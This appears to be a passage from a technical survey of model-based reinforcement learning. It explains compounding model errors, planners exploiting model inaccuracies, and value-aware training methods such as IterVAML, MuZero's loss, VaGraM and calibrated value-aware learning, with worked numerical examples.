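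Some of the looseness comes from how mathematicians usually prove the lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that standard proofs let the model misplace fresh probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They derived the exact worst case. If the model's rewards are correct, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most a fraction $\delta$ of the next-state probability is wrong in any state, then the error in value is at most:

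$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.07$, the limit on the error is about 87 out of a possible 100, even though this version of the limit is as tight as it can be.

In the construction that Lobel and Parr use to prove tightness, the real environment has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its value is 100. The model adds a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state where the reward is 0 forever. This error of 0.01 nats per step cuts the predicted value to about 50. The reverse error is more dangerous for a planner. If the real chance of falling is 1% and the model's estimate is 0.1%, the predicted value is 91 when the true value is 50, so the planner would turn down a guaranteed 70. The average divergence is even smaller in this case, about 0.007 nats, because the agent spends much of its time in the second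 state, where the model is right.

These are worst cases, so a planner with a bound of 1,400 may still do well, but low prediction error alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### One-step errors in long simulations

To simulate several steps, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. Writing $f_\theta$ for a model that outputs a single next state, a three-step prediction is:

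$$\hat{s}_{t+3} = f_\theta\big(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_t, a_t), a_{t+1}), a_{t+2}\big)$$

The second and third calls start from states that already contain errors. How much this matters depends on the system. Suppose the state is a single number that the true dynamics multiply by $\rho$ at each step, and the model adds a fixed error $e$ every time. After $h$ steps the total error is

$$e\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{h-1})$$

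With $\rho = 0.5$, the total never exceeds $2e$, because the system halves the existing error at each step before the model adds another $e$. After 20 steps, the total is $20e$ with $\rho = 1$ and about $187e$ with $\rho = 1.2$.

Lambert and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in neural networks trained on simulated systems. In stable systems, the error soon levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply as the system approached instability, and in unstable systems the error grew too fast to plot. Adding random noise made predictions worse but didn't make the error grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 variables to 81, while keeping the dynamics comparable, also had little effect on how fast the error grew.

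Prediction errors don't always keep growing, but Lambert and colleagues found that in most cases they level off only after the predictions have become useless for control. On the simplest systems in their study, a model that always predicts a state of zero had about the same long-run error as the neural network. A planner could not use that model to choose between actions, because its predictions are the same for every action.

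Talvitie (2016) showed in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification makes compounding errors worse, using a small video game called Shooter. The agent moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each bullet costs 1 point, hitting a target earns 10, and hitting its moving bullseye earns 10 more. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so no model of this type can predict its next position. Everything else in the game is perfectly predictable.

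This flaw matters even though the agent could score well without ever aiming for the bullseyes. The first image simulated by the model with the lowest possible one-step error may show a bullseye in an impossible position. The model has never trained on such an image, so its next prediction contains more errors, and these spread. After a few steps the targets tend to disappear, and the model is useless for planning.

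Another model in the same class makes the same errors on real images but makes sensible predictions from impossible ones, so its simulations recover and a planner can use it. The two models would score the same on any test of one-step accuracy on real data.

Talvitie checked this explanation by testing a version of the game with fixed bullseyes, where a perfect model was available. Ordinary one-step training produced good play in that version but failed when the bullseyes moved. A lack of relevant data probably does not explain the failure, because the training data in both versions came partly from the current policy. Training the model to predict real images from its own flawed ones restored good play with moving bullseyes.

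The method learned more slowly than ordinary training when a perfect model was available. It can also be unstable. When Talvitie used a single model for every step of a long simulation, attempts to correct large errors created even larger ones, and performance collapsed.

Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, point out that scoring a model on whole trajectories doesn't expose it to its own errors if training supplies the true state at every step, because the trajectory score is then just a sum of one-step scores. They tested losses that reduce the influence of outliers, including one that runs the model on its own predictions. Across 18 simulated systems, their multi-step losses improved long-range prediction, but they didn't test whether planners would benefit.

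### Model exploitation

So far, the errors could have fallen anywhere. A planner makes them more harmful because its search favours actions that the model overrates.

Suppose a planner compares several action sequences that are all worth exactly 0. The model's estimate of each is off by an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Every estimate is right on average, but the planner takes the highest one. Its average is $0.56\sigma$ with two candidates, $1.5\sigma$ with 10 and $2.5\sigma$ with 100. In general,

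$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat{Q}_i\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}_i\big]$$

where $\hat{Q}_i$ is the estimated value of candidate $i$.

If all the candidates are worth the same, this only makes the planner overoptimistic. But if one sequence is better than the rest, the planner may also choose the wrong one. Suppose the good sequence is worth 1, the model values it correctly, and $\sigma = 0.5$. The chance that at least one worthless alternative looks better is 21% with 10 alternatives and 90% with 100. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the planner does worse with 100 because it searches more widely. Real models tend to make similar errors on similar sequences, so 100 candidates usually provide far fewer than 100 independent chances to choose wrongly.

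Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, trace the phrase "model exploitation" to papers from 2018 and 2019, although researchers had described controllers as exploiting models since at least 1996. They propose a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_\theta(\pi') > J_\theta(\pi)$$

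Model A in the opening example is exploitable because it ranks the risky action above the safe one, reversing their true order. Model B is also inaccurate, but it ranks every policy correctly.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains some policy and all slight variations of it, a model either ranks every policy in the set correctly, rates them all the same, or reverses the order of at least one pair. So a model that treats some unequal policies as equally good, but doesn't rate all policies the same, must also rank some worse policy above a better one.

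The proof considers small changes to a policy. At each policy, there is a direction of change that raises the true return fastest and a direction that raises the predicted return fastest. Unless these directions are the same, some small change raises the predicted return while lowering the true one. If they are the same at every policy, the true and predicted returns rank policies identically.

Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the result still holds among policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds among nearly deterministic policies. The same theorem covers reward functions, so if a proxy reward ranks policies differently from the true reward, a set of this kind must contain two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

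The theorem has important limits. It covers only finite sets of states and actions. It proves that a reversal exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and a planner may never find it. A relaxed version addresses the size of reversals by counting only those where the model and reality each prefer their favoured policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ again be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces. Then no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most:

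$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model that misplaces up to 1% of the probability is then safe for an effective horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 100 steps would require cutting the error to about 0.01%. This condition guarantees complete safety for every pair of policies, and many planners work well even when it is far from met.

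An agent can also exploit model errors without an explicit search. A Dyna agent learns its value function partly from simulated steps, so a model error can corrupt the values of real states. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, using Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. They set all initial values high and gave the agent a model whose only flaw was that it predicted moves into the border.

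The model predicts that moving towards the border leads to a border state, which still has its high initial value. The update passes some of that value to the real state next to the border, so the agent heads there instead of towards the goal. Since the agent can never enter the border, it never gets the real experience that would correct the border's value directly. Three versions of Dyna got stuck in this way. Two other versions, which never updated a real state towards the value of a simulated one, learned to reach the goal.

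Aminmansour and colleagues designed Borderworld to have these conditions, so they also tested models learned from data in three standard tasks. In two of them, the three vulnerable versions of Dyna did worse than Q-learning, a model-free method, which suggests that their simulated experience was harmful. In the third task, cartpole, all but one of the Dyna versions beat Q-learning.

Real experience corrects overestimates better than underestimates. An agent that overrates the risky action will take it, eventually lose 20, and can then update its model. But if it underrates a good action, it will avoid that action and collect no data that could reveal the mistake. Aminmansour and colleagues make the same point about simulated states whose values are too low. An agent that keeps learning may therefore correct its worst overestimates and still behave in a mediocre way.

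### Which causes would disappear with unlimited data and capacity?

Maximum likelihood training would recover the true dynamics exactly if it had unlimited data covering every action in every state and a network that could represent those dynamics. The model would then have no errors that could compound or that the planner could exploit. If any one of these conditions fails, errors can remain.

Unlimited data would remove sampling error. The agent would see enough disasters to estimate their rate, and the 35% chance of seeing none in 10 tries would no longer matter. But a network that can't represent both the bit and the disaster would still have to get one of them wrong, and maximising likelihood would still mean getting the bit right. In Shooter, neither more data nor a larger network would help, because the model's input doesn't show which way the bullseye is moving. The model would need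 to see the previous image as well.

A model with unlimited capacity would not have to give up relevant detail to fit irrelevant detail, but it would still have sampling error, and the planner would still tend to select plans with overestimated returns. The kind of data also matters as much as the amount. If a policy never takes a risky action, even a billion transitions from it contain no information about that action's consequences, and a larger network cannot supply it.

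Unlike the other causes, compounding and exploitation magnify errors that come from elsewhere. Both shrink as the model improves, and a stable system or a short horizon limits the damage. Exploitation is harder to eliminate because the planner can still prefer a worse policy to a better one until the model ranks every policy correctly.

There is also a good argument that the failure comes from ignoring uncertainty about the dynamics, not from training the model by likelihood. Wei and colleagues point out that, from a Bayesian perspective, learning from one-step transitions is optimal in theory if the agent accounts for that uncertainty when it acts. The usual method instead fits one model and plans as if it were true.

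Suppose the agent in the opening example has tried the risky action 10 times without a disaster. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the disaster's probability is 0, so the planner values the action at 2 and takes it. A Bayesian agent that initially considered every probability equally likely would now put the chance of disaster on the next try at 1 in 12. It would value the risky action at about 0.17 and choose the safe one. This calculation is easy for a single unknown probability but generally intractable for the parameters of a neural network.

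## Can a model be trained to get values right instead of states?

A planner uses predicted states to estimate future reward, so an error in a predicted state matters only if it changes that estimate. Value-aware training therefore penalises a model only for errors in predicted value. The agent MuZero reached superhuman play in Go and chess with a model trained in roughly this way. But with neural networks, the simplest versions of value-aware training have often done worse than maximum-likelihood training, and agents that use it successfully usually also train the model to predict states.

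### Measuring error in value

The dynamics appear in only one place in the Bellman equation, the average over next states. If we replace the true dynamics $p$ with a model $p_\theta$, the rewards cancel and the value of an action changes by $\gamma \sum_{s'} [p(s' \mid s,a) - p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)]\,V(s')$. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training the model to make this difference small. Dropping the constant $\gamma$ and squaring gives the loss for one state and action:

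$$\ell_V(s,a) = \Big(\sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big)^2$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the data. If the loss is zero everywhere, updating $V$ with the model gives the same result as updating it with the real environment.

In the two-model example, Model A puts the chance of the −20 disaster at 0.02 instead of 0.1, so it values the risky action at 1.56 when the true value is −0.2. Its squared value error is $1.76^2$, or about 3.1. Model B guesses the irrelevant bit but has the right chance of disaster, so its error is 0. The value-aware loss therefore ranks Model B above Model A, reversing the ranking by likelihood.

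The difficulty is that nobody knows $V$ before solving the problem. Farahmand and colleagues' answer was to choose a set $\mathcal{F}$ of value functions that the planner might produce, and to train against the worst of them:

$$L(s,a) = \sup_{V \in \mathcal{F}} \Big(\sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big)^2$$

Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, explains how this relates to likelihood through a chain of inequalities:

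$$\Big|\sum_{s'} (p - p_\theta)\,V\Big| \;\le\; \|p - p_\theta\|_1 \max|V| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)}\;\max|V|$$

Here $\|p - p_\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A model with a small KL divergence therefore has a small value error for every value function of limited size, which is another justification for maximum likelihood. But the right-hand side can far exceed the actual error. It is 8.2 for Model A, whose actual error is 1.76, and 23.5 for Model B, whose actual error is 0. Farahmand gives the extreme case where $\mathcal{F}$ contains only constant functions, so every model has zero value error, however large its KL divergence.

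The usefulness of the worst-case loss depends on the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function with values between −20 and 20, including those that depend on the bit, the worst-case loss is 10.2 for Model A and 400 for Model B, so training would favour Model A again. If we remove the functions that depend on the bit, Model B's loss falls to 0 and Model A's stays at 10.2. So the designer has to know something about what is relevant before training starts.

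The worst case is also hard to compute. Farahmand and colleagues derived the gradient they needed for value functions that are linear in a fixed set of features, but finding the worst value function that a neural network could represent is much harder.

### The link to Wasserstein distance

In many physical tasks, similar states have similar values. We can express this by requiring that $|V(s_1) - V(s_2)| \le C\,d(s_1,s_2)$, where $d$ is a distance between states and $C$ is a constant. Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions of this kind, then

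$$L(s,a) = \big(C\; W(p, p_\theta)\big)^2$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. If we imagine each distribution as a pile of sand, $W$ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting the amount moved times the distance. KL divergence, by contrast, depends only on the probability that the model gives to what really happens, so it treats a near miss and a wild error alike if both give the true outcome the same probability.

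The proof uses a standard theorem that $W$ equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all Lipschitz functions with $C = 1$. Asadi and colleagues also gave a condition under which actual value functions are Lipschitz. Let $K_R$ be the fastest rate at which rewards change with the state, and $K_T$ the same for the next-state distribution, measured by $W$. If $\gamma K_T < 1$, then $C$ is at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K_T)$. A system that multiplies the gap between two states by 1.2 at every step fails this condition at $\gamma = 0.99$.

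However, the distance between two states may not reflect how relevant their difference is. Suppose the good outcome and the disaster are one unit apart, and so are the two values of the bit. The true value function changes by 22 between the two outcomes, so $C$ must be at least 22. With $C = 22$, Model A misplaces 0.08 of the probability and has a worst-case loss of $(22 \times 0.08)^2 \approx 3.1$, while Model B misplaces 0.5 and has a worst-case loss of $(22 \times 0.5)^2 = 121$. The loss again favours Model A. A distance that ignored the bit would correct this. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the choice of distance determines which differences an algorithm treats as large. But choosing that distance requires the same knowledge as choosing $\mathcal{F}$.

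### Using the current value estimate

Farahmand's 2018 method avoids the worst case by looking at what the planner does. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a rough value function $V_0$ and improves it repeatedly:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s'), \qquad V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a Q_{k+1}(s,a)$$

To compute $Q_1$ correctly, a model only has to give the right average of $V_0$. To compute $Q_2$, it only has to give the right average of $V_1$. At each round the agent already has the one function that matters, so it can train the model on

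$$L_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(V_k(s'_i) - \sum_{s'} p_\theta(s' \mid s_i,a_i)\,V_k(s')\Big)^2$$

Iterative value-aware model learning (IterVAML) uses each newly trained model for one round of value iteration, then trains the model again using the resulting value function.

Farahmand proved that, with unlimited data, each round's value error approaches that of the best model in the chosen class. The final policy's loss in return is at most the model's value error multiplied by $2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, about 19,600 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and by a coefficient for how far the agent might stray from the data. This coefficient is infinite if some policy can reach states that the data never cover, so the guarantee still requires relevant data. The bound grows as fast with the horizon as the simulation lemma's, but model errors that don't affect value no longer loosen it.

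The proof assumes that every round uses fresh, independent data. It also assumes that mixing any two models in the class gives another model in the class, a condition that fixed-size neural networks generally don't satisfy. Farahmand left experiments for later work.

### Value equivalence

In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues approached the subject from the other direction, asking which models have no value error at all. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, summarise the definitions. Let $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ be the Bellman update of a function $v$ under policy $\pi$, meaning the expected next reward plus the discounted average of $v$ at the next state. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$ be the same update computed with the model. Given a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, a model is value equivalent of order $k$ if

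$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^{\,k}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}^{\,k}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

where the superscript means applying the update $k$ times.

As $k$ grows, repeated updates converge to the value function of $\pi$ from any starting function, so the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ stops mattering. This limit is proper value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2021. It requires only that every policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the real environment.

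Fewer models qualify as $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ grow. After the risky action in the example, the next state can be any of four combinations of outcome and bit. Suppose that $\Pi$ contains only the policy that takes this action, and $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the function whose value is 2 after the good outcome and −20 after the disaster. A model qualifies if it gives the disaster a total probability of 0.1, whatever it predicts about the bit, so Model B qualifies but Model A does not. Adding a function that depends on the bit rules out Model B too, and only the true dynamics remain. But if $\Pi$ contains only the policy that takes the safe action, a model's predictions about the risky action make no difference, so Model A could qualify.

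The same happens in larger environments. With $n$ states, the next-state distribution for a given state and action has $n-1$ free numbers. If $\Pi$ covers every action, each new value function adds one equation for every state and action. With $n-1$ sufficiently different value functions, the true dynamics are the only solution, so a model meant to work for everything has to learn the full dynamics. According to He and colleagues, the largest class of properly value-equivalent models that guarantees optimal planning is the one that covers all deterministic policies, which is demanding for a model trained on one agent's experience.

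### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, plans with a learned model instead of the true rules of the game, which its predecessor AlphaZero used. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set new records on Atari games.

The model has three parts. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state, a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward. A prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a value and a probability for each action. The planner, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these parts to explore a tree of possible futures, returning more often to actions that look promising. The share of visits each action receives becomes the policy for that move.

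To train the model, MuZero takes a recorded sequence of real steps, encodes the first observation, and runs the dynamics function through the same actions. At each of the simulated steps it adds up three losses:

$$\sum_{k}\Big[\ell^{r}\big(\hat{r}_{k},\, r_{t+k}\big) + \ell^{v}\big(\hat{v}_{k},\, v^{\text{target}}_{t+k}\big) + \ell^{\pi}\big(\hat{\pi}_{k},\, \pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k}\big)\Big]$$

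The first loss term compares the predicted reward with the real one. The second compares the predicted value with the discounted sum of the next $n$ real rewards and the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. The third compares the predicted action probabilities with the share of search visits each action received. No term compares the latent state with anything in the real environment, so it can encode anything that leads to the right rewards, values and policies.

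*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a loss for proper value equivalence. However, the result covers the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data, while a planner needs to evaluate policies that the agent has not yet tried.

To test how much this matters, He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on cartpole, 30 on a simulated lunar lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. At states from each agent's own play, they compared the rewards a policy would actually collect over the next few steps with the rewards the agent's model predicted. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and the error grew as the evaluated policy differed more from the one that had collected the data. This limits how much MuZero can improve its policy by planning.

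MuZero still plays well, and in these experiments search gave much better results than simply following the policy network's action probabilities. He and colleagues give two reasons why search can work with such a limited model. Search uses the value network to evaluate the end of a simulated sequence, which may account for part of the benefit. It also gives each action a bonus proportional to the probability that the policy network assigns to it, so it mostly considers familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. They suspect that the model mainly makes the value and policy predictions more powerful and does little to help the agent discover new behaviour.

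### When the value estimate is wrong

An iterative value-aware loss trains the model against the agent's current value estimate. That estimate comes from a network that starts with random weights and improves with training only at states like those in the data. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) identifies two ways this makes the loss fail.

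An untrained model may predict a state far from anything the agent has seen, where the value estimate is meaningless. If that estimate happens to match the value of the real next state, the loss is zero and training stops correcting the prediction. When the agent later updates its value estimate, the two values no longer match. Training should then move the model's predictions towards realistic states, but the loss has many local minima and the model can get stuck or diverge.

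They saw this in a pendulum swing-up task. With linear models, the value-aware loss trained reliably. With a small neural network, training converged at first, then diverged as soon as they updated the value function. The model had learned to predict states that the pendulum could never reach.

Ângelo Lovatto and colleagues had already reported poor results in a 2020 workshop paper subtitled *When Theory Does Not Meet Practice*. Voelcker and colleagues cite it as evidence that the theoretically motivated methods perform badly with deep networks.

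Their own remedy, VaGraM, never evaluates the value function at a predicted state. If the prediction $\hat{s}$ is close to the real next state $s'$, the difference in value is approximately

$$V(\hat{s}) - V(s') \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s')\,\big(\hat{s}_j - s'_j\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the variables that make up the state. The agent has data at $s'$, so the slopes there are more trustworthy than values elsewhere.

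Squaring this sum would still leave a problem, because errors in different variables can cancel. Suppose the value rises by 2 for each unit of one variable and falls by 2 for each unit of another. A prediction that is 100 units too high in both would have no loss at all, even though the approximation is useless that far away. VaGraM therefore squares each term before adding:

$$L_{\text{VaGraM}} = \sum_i \sum_j \Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\Big)^2 \big(\hat{s}_{i,j} - s'_{i,j}\big)^2$$

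This is the ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each variable in each transition. If none of the slopes is zero, only predicting the real next state gives zero loss. So the method still trains the model to predict states, but uses the value function to set how much each error counts.

Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by changing only the model's loss in model-based policy optimization. With the standard network of four layers and 200 units per layer, VaGraM did no better than maximum likelihood. With smaller networks of 64 units per layer, VaGraM kept almost all of its original return, while the agent using a likelihood-trained model quickly lost performance and, with the smallest network, could not keep the robot upright.

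They then added irrelevant variables with complicated dynamics of their own. Adding five made little difference to either method. With 15, VaGraM's return was significantly higher, and with 20 both methods failed. The result with 15 matches the theory's prediction that value-aware training should help when the model cannot fit everything. The failure with 20 shows how much VaGraM depends on the value estimate, which had not learned to separate relevant from irrelevant variables. Wang and colleagues' attempt to estimate relevance from a fitted value function failed in a similar way.

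### A hidden penalty on uncertainty

Value-aware losses have another problem when the model is stochastic, meaning that it outputs a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. This problem remains even if the value function is perfect. The iterative loss needs the average value over the model's distribution of next states. Calculating that average usually takes too much computation, so practical algorithms draw a sample $\hat{s}$ from the model and compare $V(\hat{s})$ with $V(s')$, the value of the real next state. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of this sampling.

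Write $\hat{\mu}$ for the model's average value and $\mu$ for the true average. We can split the difference into three parts:

$$V(\hat{s}) - V(s') = \big[V(\hat{s}) - \hat{\mu}\big] + \big[\hat{\mu} - \mu\big] + \big[\mu - V(s')\big]$$

The first and last parts average to zero. They are also independent, because the model's sample has nothing to do with which next state really occurred. So when we square the sum and take the average, all the cross terms vanish:

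$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat{s}) - V(s'))^2\big] = (\hat{\mu} - \mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big[V(\hat{s})\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The first term is the value-aware loss we wanted. The middle term is the variance of the model's own values, which training can lower by making the model overconfident. The last term depends only on the environment, so training cannot change it.

In the two-model example, the good outcome and the disaster differ by 22 in value, so the true variance is $22^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 43.6$. The table gives the expected loss for several ways of predicting the risky action.

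| Prediction | Squared error in average value | Variance of model's values | Variance of real values | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect stochastic model | 0 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 87.1 |
| Model A (2% chance of disaster) | 3.1 | 9.5 | 43.6 | 56.1 |
| No chance of disaster | 4.8 | 0 | 43.6 | 48.4 |
| One state worth −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The perfect model has the highest loss of the four. A deterministic model that predicts the right average value, −0.2, has half that loss, but no real state in this example has that value. If the model can predict only the two real outcomes, its expected loss is $48.4 + 387q$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to the disaster. Training would therefore push $q$ to zero, and the planner would take the risky action.

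Averaging the values of $k$ samples before squaring divides the middle term by $k$. In the example, however, the best $q$ is still zero with five samples, and it rises to 0.056 with 10 and 0.096 with 100. The true probability is 0.1.

Voelcker and colleagues' solution is to estimate the unwanted variance from the same samples and subtract it:

$$L_{\text{CVAML}} = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V(\hat{s}_j) - V(s')\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\,\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}\big[V(\hat{s})\big]$$

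This is called calibrated value-aware model learning (CVAML). It needs at least two samples, which are easy to get because they come from the model, not the environment. The factor $1/k$ follows the proof in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text omits this factor, so with four samples it would overcorrect and favour models that are too uncertain. With the right correction, the perfect model's expected loss in the example falls to 43.6, equal to the deterministic model's and lower than those of the other two.

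MuZero-style training also has a problem with stochastic models, because it trains the value function with the same loss. If the real next state was the disaster but the model samples the good outcome, the update pulls the value of the good outcome towards −20. Even with perfect dynamics, the loss in the example is lowest when both outcomes have a value of −0.2. This is the correct average, but the agent can no longer tell success from disaster. Subtracting a variance term does not restore the individual values, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using CVAML only for the model and training the value function with an ordinary method.

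### What the corrected loss achieves

The first tests of these predictions used randomly generated problems with 50 states, each of which could lead to 10 others. The models were too simple to represent the dynamics exactly. Across 1,000 problems for each setting, CVAML reliably had lower error in predicted value than the alternatives, including a model trained on KL divergence, except in almost deterministic environments. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments. This fits the theory, because the bias depends on the model's randomness rather than the environment's, and the models' predictions were very uncertain at the start of training.

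The harder tests were seven tasks with simulated humanoid and dog bodies. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved results on the humanoid tasks but had less effect on the dog tasks. Correcting the IterVAML loss made less difference. It made the models more uncertain, as intended, but did not noticeably change their value error. Overall, the IterVAML losses did better than the MuZero-style ones, even though IterVAML had earlier been considered unstable.

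The uncorrected loss does no harm when the model is deterministic, because the variance term is then zero. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a deterministic model can be enough even in a random environment. If the latent states form one connected region and the value function is continuous, some latent state has exactly the average value needed. In the example, this would be a state worth −0.2 that corresponds to neither outcome. In their experiments, deterministic models with the IterVAML loss did best on the humanoid tasks, but stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. They suggest that this is because a stochastic model's errors are harder to exploit.

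All of these agents also had an auxiliary loss, which trains the model to predict the next latent state. For a deterministic model it is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \big\|f_\theta(\varphi(s), a) - \varphi(s')\big\|^2$$

where $\varphi$ is the encoder and $f_\theta$ the dynamics function. Researchers call this self-prediction, because the target comes from the agent's own encoder. It gives the model something to learn before the value estimate is any good, which helps most when rewards are rare.

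In this design, neither value-aware training nor self-prediction was enough on its own. Without the auxiliary loss, the agents struggled on the dog tasks and failed completely on the humanoid tasks. With only the auxiliary loss, the agent made no progress on the humanoid tasks and did only slightly better than a model-free agent on one of the dog tasks.

The two losses can also conflict. In a random environment, self-prediction pushes a deterministic model towards the average next latent state. The value of that average state usually differs from the average value of the possible next states. The two values agree only if the value function is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

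### Do agents need a value-aware loss?

Wei and colleagues found four kinds of remedy for objective mismatch in 46 papers. Value equivalence was the most common, though newer work had moved towards other approaches. Many successful agents combine it with state prediction. TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent for continuous control, trains its model with a MuZero-style value loss and self-prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes TD-MPC2 as a point where model-based methods converge.

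Agents without a value-aware loss remain competitive. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, trains its model mainly to reconstruct observations and predict rewards. It beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Voelcker and colleagues argue that Dreamer's type of model has been weaker in continuous control and takes much more computation to run. Comparing whole agents doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the agents also differ in their networks, planners and data. In the Hopper experiments, which isolate that effect, the value-aware loss helped only when the network was too small or the state contained many distractions.

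Predicting states can also make a model easier to reuse on a new task, an advantage that tests on a single task cannot measure. In Wang and colleagues' gridworld, colour mattered only in the second task. A model that is value equivalent for the first task could predict any colour, so an agent given the second task would have to retrain it. A model trained by likelihood on the same data would already have learned to predict the colour.

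## Can a model be trained directly for the return it produces?

A value-aware loss scores a model by how well it predicts values. We could instead score it by the real return of the policy it leads to. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\pi_\theta) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} J_\theta(\pi)$$

The inner level finds the best policy for the current model. The outer level changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that this policy gets a higher return in the real environment. Neither level optimizes prediction accuracy. In small tasks, this approach has produced good policies from models whose predictions were worse than an untrained network's. But it is hard to scale, because $\theta$ affects the real return only through the solution of a whole reinforcement learning problem.

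### Predicting costs to choose a route

The simplest case has a single decision and no dynamics. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider programs that predict costs, such as travel times on roads, and pass them to a solver that picks the cheapest option. Let $c$ be the true costs, $\hat{c}$ the predicted ones and $w^*(\hat{c})$ the option that the solver picks. Their loss is the extra cost of acting on the prediction:

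$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Training a predictor on a loss like this is called decision-focused learning. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate it with two roads, 20 past observations and one input variable. A least-squares fit gives a straight line for each road's travel time. The lines follow the curved data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the solver picks the slower road over a wide range of inputs. Another pair of lines lies far from the data but crosses in the right place, so the solver picks the faster road for all 20 observations.

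The loss is difficult to minimise. Suppose road A takes 20 minutes and road B takes 24, and let $d$ be the predicted time for B minus the predicted time for A. The loss is 0 if $d$ is positive and 4 if it is negative, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the loss with a convex upper bound, SPO+, which here is $\max(0,\, 4 - 2d)$. This falls steadily as $d$ increases, reaching 0 when the model predicts that A is 2 minutes faster. They proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises the original loss if the data's distribution is fully known and the quantities being predicted have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. In their shortest-path experiments, the benefit of SPO+ generally grew as the linear model fitted the true values less well.

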